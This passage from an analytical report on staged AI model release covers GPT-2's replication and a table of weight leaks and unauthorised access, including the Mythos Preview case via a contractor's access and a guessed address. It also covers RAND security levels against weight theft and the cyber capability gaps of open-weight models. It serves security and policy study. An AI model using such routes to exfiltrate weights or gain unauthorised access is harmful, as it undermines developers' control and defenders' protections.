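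In an early Cornell experiment, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. To imitate a disinformation operation, a person generated the samples and picked some of them to show. The result therefore measures what a human operator can achieve with the model's help, which is the relevant threat, more than the average quality of the model's unselected output.

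In the survey by model size, going from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the credibility score by 0.65 points, and going on to 1.5 billion raised it by only 0.19. OpenAI gave the small second increase as a reason for being more willing to publish the full model. In a staged release, measurements on one version are supposed to inform the decision about the next, as they did here. The small increase also suggests that an early copy of the largest version would have been of limited benefit, since the version OpenAI had already published could produce text almost as convincing. But credibility is a narrow measure. A larger model may also need fewer attempts for each usable article, which would matter to somebody who wants thousands of them.

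The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. Detection software had low accuracy on this text, but it could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was using a machine. OpenAI then looked for attempts at misuse. By November it had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual instances of misuse. It admitted that it could not know about every threat.

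To detect machine-written text, OpenAI built a classifier that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Even so, most of the posts such a classifier flags could be human-written if machine-written posts are rare. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the classifier also wrongly flags 5% of the human posts. It then flags 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are human-written. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of post, about one in eleven would be. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate, and it recommended combining software with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

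One finding counted against withholding the model. Text from larger versions was harder to recognise, but training a classifier on it made the classifier more accurate and robust. Researchers without access to the largest version therefore lacked some of the best material for building defences. OpenAI had partly compensated in May by publishing about 250,000 samples from each of the four sizes at each setting. Anyone could use these to train a detector for GPT-2 as OpenAI had built it, but they were less helpful against retrained versions, which the Middlebury study suggested were the harder problem.

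### The copies

On 20 August 2019, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Shevlane used interviews to explain how several of these groups got a copy and what they decided to do with it.

In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that they had built to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. The project had taken less than two months. Participants in their experiments found propaganda written by Grover more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team kept the largest version off the internet, in line with OpenAI's approach, but sent it to researchers who asked by e-mail. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for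 their names on Google. The team also published its training code, which OpenAI had not done.

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, announced his own copy in June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He told Shevlane that the project took him around 200 hours, that he had barely used the necessary tools before, and that the code OpenAI had released was about 80% of what he needed. Google gave him the computing power, which he valued at about $43,000. He also said that OpenAI's secrecy had made GPT-2 mysterious and scary, which made copying it more appealing to someone with a hacker's temperament. Commey assumes that attackers work harder to get more valuable capabilities, and Leahy's account suggests that a public warning can similarly motivate people who mean no harm.

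OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, spoke to Leahy at length about possible misuse and partly persuaded him. A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI, then made a different argument. He thought publishing this model would do little direct harm, but he wanted AI researchers to get used to respecting a colleague's request for time, and to do so before more dangerous models arrived. Leahy changed his mind at once. By then he also knew that his copy was considerably worse than the original. Leahy's *Addendum* argues that the copy could still have saved somebody else computing power in building a better one, and that publishing it would have undermined his point.

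OpenAI's lead ended on 22 August, two days after it released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy in *OpenGPT-2*. The copy mostly scored a little worse at predicting text than the full GPT-2 and better than the next size down. They estimated that one training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and argued that if two master's students with no experience in language modelling could copy GPT-2, a great many other people could too. Gokaslan later told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could have done it for under $10,000.

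The Brown students built their model by adapting Grover's published training code. The Grover team had withheld its most capable weights as a precaution, but the code it released saved the students much of the work. Others can therefore copy a withheld model without anyone breaking an agreement. How easily they can do so depends on how much the published material leaves for them to do, and for GPT-2 it removed most of the work.

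In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2. Users could specify the style and content of its text, for example by asking it to write like an online conspiracy theory forum. Critics of OpenAI's caution had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use for deception, and CTRL weakened that argument. The Grover team released its largest model the same month, on the grounds that similar ones were now available.

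### How much time OpenAI gained

The Brown model appeared 189 days after the first announcement and 75 days before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. By that measure, 72% of the planned delay passed before GPT-2 was copied. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it took a malicious actor about four to seven months to get a downloadable model similar to the full version. Grover arrived roughly four months after the announcement, and CTRL arrived after about seven.

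The outside researchers had less time than this suggests because they did not get the largest model in February. OpenAI began sharing it with them in early May, which left a planned window of about six months. The Brown copy came out about three and a half months into that window, two days after OpenAI had described the partners' results as preliminary. The gap before the first outside stage reduced the useful lead, as it does in the formula, although the threat here was independent copying rather than theft.

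Much of the time OpenAI gained depended on other organisations choosing to wait. Hugging Face, then a small company working on conversational AI, trained its own model and said it would publish nothing larger than OpenAI had. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, did the same even though it thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. NVIDIA trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 in August and released the code but withheld the weights, which the senior member of OpenAI attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane argues that companies can follow such a norm more easily than universities because they can review papers before publication and employ people to think about policy. Salesforce, an exception, consulted the Partnership on AI before releasing CTRL but did not contact OpenAI.

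Other commercial interests made copying easier. The main obstacle to copying GPT-2 was the price of computing power, and a Google research programme gave the Brown students their computing time for free. Leahy, the Grover team and Salesforce also used Google's cloud computers. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google helped because every such project advertised its chips, which were for a while much easier to use than NVIDIA's for training models like GPT-2. Google's staff did, however, ask the Brown students to release their model quietly.

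Leahy's case shows that a developer can sometimes regain time by talking to the person who holds a copy. This works only if the developer knows who that person is and the person cares about the consequences. A thief who took the weights to use them is unlikely to announce a publication date and invite objections.

### Why OpenAI kept to its schedule

After the Brown model and CTRL were released, withholding the full GPT-2 did almost nothing to stop determined people from getting a similar model. OpenAI still waited until 5 November to release it, explaining that it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release to learn from. But the senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the final decision to publish.

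Those two explanations are compatible. The copies made publication less risky, but OpenAI still had a reason not to rush because it wanted to complete the experiment. In the pre-release game described in the previous section, a laboratory that only wants to keep a capability from an attacker should publish as soon as the attacker has it. But OpenAI also wanted to finish its studies and set a precedent, and both were still worth doing after 22 August.

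### Critics and defenders

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics who work on language software at first responded mostly negatively. By his summary, they complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract attention. Shevlane thinks this suspicion was hard to avoid. A laboratory that calls its own work dangerously new is also claiming credit for a breakthrough, and GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of known methods. It beat the previous record on one standard test of text prediction by less than a point.

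A more substantial objection was that secrecy hurt defenders. Zellers told Shevlane that he considered non-release the greatest danger, because researchers who could not study large models would be unable to counter adversaries who built their own. Vanya Cohen of the Brown team argued similarly in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI's finding about detectors partly supports him. Many researchers also disliked waiting with the general public while four chosen groups and some journalists used the larger versions.

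Supporters mostly defended staged release as a practice rather than its effect on GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research can progress sustainably only if researchers consider how people might misuse what they release, and that fake media had never been so easy to produce. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI told MIT Technology Review that the experiment had been useful because it made researchers work through the details of when and how to publish. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staged release had achieved little in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Clark similarly said that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

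Later events have not settled the argument about harm. Nobody found serious misuse of GPT-2 before or after the copies appeared. The danger may have been small, as critics argued, or nobody may have been in a position to see the misuse. The cost of training a model of GPT-2's class fell very quickly, from the Brown team's $50,000 to around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Any benefit OpenAI got from waiting could only have come in the first months.

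### Later leaks

In the years after GPT-2, developers lost control of model files as well as their head start over imitators. The table lists the best-known cases in which outsiders obtained a model's weights or gained use of the model before the developer intended, or without its consent.

| Model | Who had legitimate access | What got out | How soon | General route | What the developer did next |
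|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Researchers, ahead of a planned public release | Weights | Before the public release on 22 August | A copy posted on the message board 4chan | Published the weights on 22 August |
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | Paying users, through a website | Weights and source code | 3 days after launch | A break-in at the company's code repositories | Confirmed the breach and kept the service running |
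| LLaMA, February–March 2023 | Researchers whose applications Meta approved | Weights of all four sizes | 7 days after the announcement | A file-sharing link posted on 4chan | Kept approving researchers and sent takedown requests |
| Mistral's "Miqu", January 2024 | Selected customers | A compressed copy of the weights | About 4 months after the main training ended | An upload by a customer's employee | Confirmed the leak and asked for credit |
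| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Companies preparing for the launch | Weights | 1 day before the public release | A download link posted on 4chan | Published the weights the next day, as planned |
| Sora, November 2024 | Invited artists and other testers, through hosted access | Use of the model | During the test period | Testers set up a public page that used their own access | Suspended early access within about three hours |
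| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations, through hosted access | Use of the model | The day of the announcement | A contractor's access and a guessed web address | Began an investigation |

LLaMA is the clearest example of a release stage that failed because it involved sending out the weights. Meta announced the language model on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the complete weights. Meta replied that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and that it still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Within another week, a programmer published software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. Takedown requests removed some of the links. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta in a letter how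 it had assessed the risks before the release. A month later, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for nearly anyone to download.

Mistral, a French AI company, also had a model leak after sharing it with a smaller group. A model called "Miqu" appeared on a popular site for sharing weights on 28 January 2024, and users soon noticed that it behaved like one of Mistral's. Three days later the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on social media that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old, watermarked model that Mistral had built on top of Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The watermark could help identify the source of a leak, but it did not make the file less useful.

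The leaks of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, and Llama 3.1 405B mattered less because their developers were about to publish the weights anyway. People who downloaded Llama 3.1 from the leaked link got it one day early. The harm from a leak depends on how much of the release schedule remains and on what the model can do. A leak of a model with no planned public release, such as Mythos 5, would remove protection that had no end date.

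### Sharing the file and sharing its use

Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and Miqu leaked after their developers gave the weights to outsiders as part of the release, so no attacker had to defeat the developers' own security. Llama 3.1 probably belongs in this group, since the copy surfaced while partners were preparing for the launch. Once a recipient has the file, the developer relies on a licence and on goodwill, and a single person can end that stage of the release by sharing the file publicly.

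With hosted access, a careless or disloyal recipient can share access to the model but not its weights. The testers who opened Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to the public were protesting what they saw as unpaid work for the company's publicity. OpenAI suspended early access the same day, and the public page stopped working. If the testers had held the weights and published them, OpenAI could not have reversed the release. OpenAI launched Sora itself two weeks later.

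NovelAI lost its model weights in a breach even though it had not shared them with anyone. The company sold access to a text and image generator through its website, and the breach happened three days after it launched the image model. In its public statement, the company described the loss as proprietary software and source code. The files in circulation also included model weights, which hobbyists ran on their own computers and blended into many later image generators. The statement may fall just short of the public confirmation that Bengio and colleagues found lacking, but the breach is the closest case in the public record to the kind of theft that threatens a capability-gated rollout. Hosting a model prevents leaks by recipients, but the developer still has to protect its own systems.

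Hosted access did not prevent unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable model. Anthropic announced the access programme on 7 April 2026 with a dozen named partners, including itself, and about 40 other organisations. That same day, a few members of a private Discord group that collected information about unreleased models began using the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group worked out where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. The Next Web judged the incident to be as much a security failure at a supplier as a failure in how Anthropic governed the model. The contractor and Mercor had both contributed to the incident, though neither had a role in choosing the defenders who would get access.

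The rollout was supposed to exclude people like the group's members, but they could use the model on the first day. They used it for "building simple websites", according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, which relayed the detail from Bloomberg. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, was not part of the programme and had no access.

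Whether this ended the defenders' lead depends on who counts as an attacker. The people known to have used the model described themselves as curious and did not attack anyone, so judging by their conduct, the defenders kept their lead. If criminals had found the same route, the defenders would have lost that lead within a day.

Anthropic could cut off the group's access only after learning of it. Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, using screenshots and a live demonstration from the group. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed that the group still had access. OpenAI stopped the Sora leak in about three hours because the testers had announced it. Two weeks with a model that can find unknown flaws and write attacks for them could be enough to do lasting damage, because any attacks prepared in that time would still work after the account was closed.

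### Why each stage adds exposure

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the Mythos leak was "bound to happen". Thousands of people across the partner organisations probably had access, and he expected the risk to increase as the group grew. This effect can be estimated by adding the rates for separate recipients in the constant-rate formula from the previous section.

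Suppose a developer gives the weights to several organisations for six months, and each leaks once in ten years on average. With four recipients, the chance of a leak during the window is 18%, and the expected lead is 5.4 months. With fifty, the chance is 92% and the expected lead falls to 2.2 months. The leak rate is illustrative, and the calculation leaves out break-ins at the developer, but the risk rises with the number of recipients even if each is equally careful.

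GPT-2 and LLaMA fit this pattern, though two cases prove little. OpenAI gave the largest versions of GPT-2 to four named partners under individual contracts. Three and a half months later, students released the first comparable model that anyone could download, which they had trained themselves. Meta sent LLaMA to a much wider group of applicants, and the weights leaked within a week. The GPT-2 partners were also easier to trace than Meta's applicants, and each risked losing a research relationship with OpenAI if it leaked the model.

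A larger group still has advantages if it can repair more software in the same time. If fifty organisations hold the weights, the file can leak permanently from any of them, whereas with hosted accounts somebody might use the model without permission only until the developer notices. Hosted access therefore lets a developer add defenders at lower risk, provided that it watches for unusual use and checks the contractors who can reach the model without being on the list of partners.

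### Copies that nobody announces

Every leak in the table became known because somebody published the file, boasted about the access or talked to a journalist. A thief who wanted to use a model for spying or crime would have good reasons to avoid all three. The delays in the table, from less than a day to about four months, come from cases where people wanted others to know, so they can't be used to estimate the typical delay before a theft. A random online group's success in reaching Mythos is evidence of a weak point but not of who else used it, so it doesn't support Lindner's inference that China must already have breached the model.

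GPT-2 gives a rare indication of how many copies of a model can exist without the public knowing. On 20 August 2019, nobody had publicly released a copy of the full model, but OpenAI already knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It learned this through private conversations, which it described as difficult because they involved confidential systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. Other groups may have had copies without telling OpenAI. All of this happened among researchers, who usually want recognition for what they build.

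The harm from an early copy is even harder to judge from these cases. GPT-2 wrote passable articles, and the leaked image models made some abuse easier, including fake nude pictures of celebrities, but none of the models whose weights got out could search widely used software for flaws as Mythos Preview does. The only outsiders known to have gained access to Mythos Preview used it to build websites. No public case yet involves a stolen copy of a highly capable model held by someone who means to use it for attacks.

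## Expert assessments of how soon weights could be stolen

Nobody has measured the theft lag of a leading AI model, so estimates have to rely on the judgement of security specialists. Some have assessed which attackers could overcome which defences, others have estimated how strong the companies' defences are, and a few have forecast when a theft will happen. Breaches in which AI companies lost something other than weights provide a little more evidence.

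### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of these judgements refer to a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US think tank RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They used the interviews and published material to define five classes of attacker and a security level for each.

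To derive the levels, the researchers listed 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a company's weights. They asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each approach in a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary protections. The experts then saw draft scores, objected where they disagreed and argued about them in workshops. The researchers assigned the defences against each approach to the level for the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1. The scores are rounded judgements, not calculated averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the approaches.

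The table gives RAND's budgets, durations and team sizes for a single operation, as Dean (2025) restates them in *Security Forecast*.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should withstand | Budget | Duration | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days | – |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | – |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Up to $1 million | Several months | About 10 |
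| 4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in standard operations | Up to $10 million | About a year | About 100 |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. Level 2 consists mostly of good industry practice, applied everywhere. At level 3, a company has to assume that the attacker may already be an employee, so it lets fewer people reach the weights. At level 4, it builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software alone. At level 5, it keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the model is serving users. In 2024 the researchers concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

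The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about state attackers. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's scale is therefore least certain for the attackers with the best chance of stealing weights early.

### From a security level to a theft lag

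The durations in the table are the time an attacker can spend, not the time a theft takes. Turning a security level into a theft lag also requires knowing how likely the defences are to hold over a stated period. RAND gave this likelihood only in words, using "likely" for levels 1 to 4 and "plausibly" for level 5. Dean counts a company as having reached a level if it has a 95% chance of protecting its weights against one operation of the matching class for two months.

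If theft comes at a constant rate, a 5% chance every two months means an average lag of a little over three years. The formula for expected lead then gives defenders an average of 5.6 months from a six-month window that opens as soon as the weights exist. These figures assume a single operation. If ten groups of the same class try independently, the average lag falls to about four months and the expected lead to 3.1 months. RAND's researchers warn that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. They estimate that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, though how many of those target AI companies is unknown.

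A developer can learn very little from the inference about attackers above its level. Under Dean's definition, a company that falls short of level 4 has a greater than 5% chance of losing its weights to a standard state operation within two months. That chance could be 6%, which would make the average lag more than two and a half years, or 99%, which would make it less than two weeks.

The theft lag is measured from the end of training, but an operation to steal the weights can start much earlier. A state that spends the year before then preparing could take the model in the first week. RAND's researchers note that states reuse the capabilities they build, so another operation costs them far less than their total investment suggests. A company that has lost one model without noticing may lose the next one much faster.

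*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) links security levels to a length of time. It proposes a defence to help a company move from level 3 to level 4 by making covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours. That would matter a great deal for staged release, but it concerns only the last part of the theft lag, when an attacker who already has access tries to get the file out unnoticed.

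RAND's assessments also describe capabilities as of 2024, before models could find unknown flaws in well-protected software without a person guiding each step. RAND's classes of attacker depend heavily on how many skilled people an attacker has, and models can now do some of those people's work. Dean forecast that by December 2026 the leading US company's best internal model could replace a team of three top hackers on tasks that take a working day. A criminal group with a model like that might perform like a better-funded one. Companies can use the same models to look for holes in their own defences, so the theft lag could become shorter or longer.

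### Where the laboratories stand

Companies publish little about their security because detailed descriptions would help attackers, but Anthropic has published more than most. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter security standard it put into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to protect against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and the company's own employees, who also make up most of RAND's third class. It covers state-sponsored programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques, so it excludes a state that designs a new attack specifically for Anthropic. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard for such attackers.

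An outside review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), criticises Anthropic for not setting a numerical threshold that its protections must meet. Without one, it is hard to estimate how soon the weights could be stolen, because "highly protected" could mean a 5% chance of theft over two months or over two years. More recently, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* put security first among the areas where the company needs to "quickly and dramatically improve".

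The only estimate for the leading laboratories as a group comes from *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. The speaker guessed that most of them were finishing level 2 and moving firmly into level 3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of level 4, but stressed that no public source confirms this. In December 2024, Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, mainly because of the risk from insiders, and thought that Google might be at level 3.

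If these estimates are right, the leading companies can probably keep amateurs and opportunistic hackers from stealing their weights throughout a typical defender-first window. They are less certain to stop major criminal groups and disloyal employees, and none of them can count on stopping a state that targets their model.

Security also varies between companies. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. When several developers have models that are good enough for the same task, a thief can steal the least protected one and end the head start that a more careful company gave its defenders.

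### Forecasts of a theft

The best-known dated forecast is in AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional US company and its Chinese rival race to automate AI research. Dean, who wrote its security analysis, expected the leading US companies to stay at level 2 through 2025, partly because about 1,000 employees could work directly with the weights. He expected them to reach level 3 in 2026, once their models were valuable enough to justify strict limits on data leaving their data centres. Level 3 does not stop a state, so in the scenario China steals the US company's best model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and steps in, and the company reaches level 5 by the end of that year.

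As of early December 2026, the predicted date of the theft has not arrived. The forecast that companies would reach level 3 during 2026 fits the estimate in the FAR.AI talk, although that estimate is also one person's judgement. The forecast date for level 5 now looks early. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies to reach that level, is aiming for 2028 or 2029 and published only a preliminary draft of its standard in March 2026.

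Dean relied partly on polls at two small security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading US company's weights before 2030, and only two disagreed. The respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security in Berkeley, so they may worry more about theft than security professionals in general do.

The 78% figure is the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability of a theft. A six-month head start could succeed even if a theft before 2030 is very likely. Someone who thinks a theft by then is only slightly more likely than not might assume a constant risk of about 1.1% a month. That implies a 6.5% chance of a theft in any given six months and an expected head start of 5.8 months. For someone who is 90% sure of a theft before 2030, the chance is 20% and the expected head start is 5.4 months.

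These figures understate the risk of theft for the models that developers most want to withhold, because attackers will also try hardest to steal those. A developer planning a release needs a forecast for one model over a few months, and no published poll has collected such forecasts.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and there still seems to have been none for leading models. This is reassuring only to the extent that the public would be likely to hear about a theft.

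Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a leading model. The lack of public reports should lower that estimate to 4% if the public would hear about nine in ten such thefts, but only to 26% if it would hear about two in ten. These starting numbers are illustrative, but judging by what experts say about state operations, the second case is closer to reality.

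Spies and competitors have reason to hide a theft, because a victim who knew of it could look for the weakness, warn others and speed up repairs. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The researchers added that most long-running intrusions by such attackers go undiscovered for years. They concluded that estimates based only on detected attacks would understate what states can do.

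The victim of a theft may not know about it either. On 16 September 2026, the security company CrowdSec (2026) learned from an outside report that someone had copied its private source code in May, and it then confirmed the leak. Although CrowdSec's business is detecting attacks, it took four months to discover this one. The company was somewhat reassured by how much the code had changed since May. A developer that took four months to discover a theft during a six-month defender-first window would not have that reassurance, because the thief would have had a capable model for most of the window.

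Governments may know more, but they may not find out in time. At a workshop in January 2025, ten participants estimated, on average, a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole leading weights in 2027. Dean raised this figure for his scenario because he expected government involvement to increase. If the government discovered 47% of thefts that quickly and announced half of those, the public would soon hear of fewer than one in four. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI companies lack access to classified intelligence about threats. An agency could therefore suspect a theft before the company does.

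Companies that discover a theft also have reasons to keep quiet, at least for a while. An announcement could frighten customers and investors, interfere with an investigation, alert the thief that the company is watching, or draw other attackers to the same weakness.

In September 2026, US agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Their willingness to make this accusation publicly makes it a little less likely that they know of a major theft of weights and are hiding it for diplomatic reasons. But distillation on that scale sends huge numbers of requests through the developer's own service, which can record them, while a covert theft of weights may leave far less evidence.

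### The Mistral code thefts and other nearby breaches

The public does hear about thieves who want to sell what they have taken. In May 2026, Mistral confirmed that attackers had accessed some of its code through a weakness in its software supply chain. Durand (2026), in *Cyberattaque contre Mistral AI*, reported that the hackers claimed to have about five gigabytes of internal files and wanted $25,000 for them. Mistral said the affected code repositories were not critical.

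On 17 September, an advertisement for Mistral's source code appeared on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, reported that the company denied any new intrusion. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, found that the code on sale looked much like the material from May. The September advertisement may therefore have offered code from the earlier theft, which makes such advertisements a poor guide to when a theft took place.

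In August, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, and charged them as alleged leading members of TeamPCP, the group behind the May attack. Police say the group compromised more than a thousand organisations and took the login details of over half a million users, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* that hackers in another breach had used stolen login details to take source code and staff data from Meta.

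These cases show that criminals can get inside AI companies' systems without the resources of a state. TeamPCP attacked many targets and asked less than the price of a new car for Mistral's code, so its operation looks closer to RAND's second class of attacker than to its fourth. If a company protected its weights no better than this code was protected, its theft lag would be short against almost any attacker.

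The breaches don't show that the weights were equally exposed. Companies can keep weights on separate systems with stricter controls, and fewer people need daily access to weights than to source code. Dean estimated that a leading model's weights would take up about four terabytes at the end of 2025, some 800 times as much data as the hackers claimed to have from Mistral. Moving that much data takes longer and gives defenders a better chance of noticing.

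These breaches also don't show how often more capable attackers succeed. The hackers in the Mistral case wanted money, so they advertised what they had taken for $25,000, and the police could then look for them. A state that stole the weights of a leading model would have no reason to advertise them, so the theft might not become known.

### Whether strong security is within reach

Optimists think companies could withstand even the most capable states within a few years if they start preparing now. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the SL5 Task Force's plan, which aims to let companies switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. Under the draft, a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in small, isolated areas within it, and physical limits on outgoing data would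 protect them even if other defences failed. Contributors include OpenAI's head of security and several Anthropic employees, among them its deputy head of security, though they do not necessarily endorse every part.

Doubters can point to problems the draft leaves open. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between data centres against a state. Commercial AI chips also lack some protections the standard requires, and chipmakers need years to add them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

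In the November 2024 poll, 15 of 27 respondents rejected the idea that a government with a budget of more than $100 billion could bring a whole leading AI project to level 5 in under six months. The Task Force's six-month plan is compatible with this result because the six months would begin only after years of preparing buildings, hardware and staff. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model to start preparing would therefore be too late to use the plan.

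Experts also disagree about models in daily use, which are harder to protect. A company can isolate a file that only its own researchers need, but a hosted model has to receive requests from outside and return answers all day. RAND's researchers said in 2024 that companies would need further research before they could serve a model to users at level 5. The Task Force's isolated network covers only development, training and internal use, so it does not solve this problem for outside defenders. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for buildings that run finished models at level 5, with strict separation between systems and hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Nobody has yet shown that such a building can keep out a determined state.

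For a staged release, this means strong security might arrive first for the period between the end of training and the first stage, before any outsider gets the model. Opening the model to selected defenders would then mean moving it, or at least a copy, somewhere harder to protect.

However, staged release only requires the weights to stay secure for a limited time. A model with a six-week gap and a six-month window has to stay out of an attacker's hands for about seven and a half months. If a company at level 5 met Dean's standard of a 95% chance over two months, and the rate were constant, it would have an 83% chance of keeping the weights safe for that long against a single top-priority operation. So even if a determined state would eventually get any file it wanted, defenders could still expect to have their full head start most of the time. But companies won't reach level 5 before 2028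 on the Task Force's timetable, and the models that defenders are using now have weaker protection.

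## Measurements of how soon others match a withheld model without stealing it

Stealing a withheld model shortens defenders' head start by at most the time left before an adequate substitute appears. Suppose selected defenders get a model today and a rival will publish an equally good one in six months. The defenders lose up to five months of their head start if a thief copies the weights after one month, and at most one month if the theft happens after five. The loss is smaller if the developer had planned to open the model to everyone before the rival's release.

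How much theft matters therefore depends on whether it happens before a competitor matches the model. Suppose a substitute arrives after exactly five months, the release window is longer than that, and the risk of theft is constant from the first day. If that risk is 5% every two months, the standard Dean used for a security level, defenders lose about nine days on average. If theft takes an average of one month, their expected loss is four months.

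Researchers can't observe most substitutes for a withheld model, since a state or company may keep its model private. Open-weight models are the exception, because their release dates are public and outsiders can test them. Attackers can also download them.

### Three measurements of the lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cyberattack tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw or breaking weak cryptography, then looked for older closed models with success rates similar to those of the open ones. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June, matched the best closed models of four months earlier.

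AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It considered the network result weaker evidence because it had few such simulations. It is also unclear from the results whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

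In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index that combines several cybersecurity tests into one score. Lee and Barry work for the research group Epoch AI, which maintains the index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 157 in March. It also lists two April models that scored higher than GLM-5.3, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

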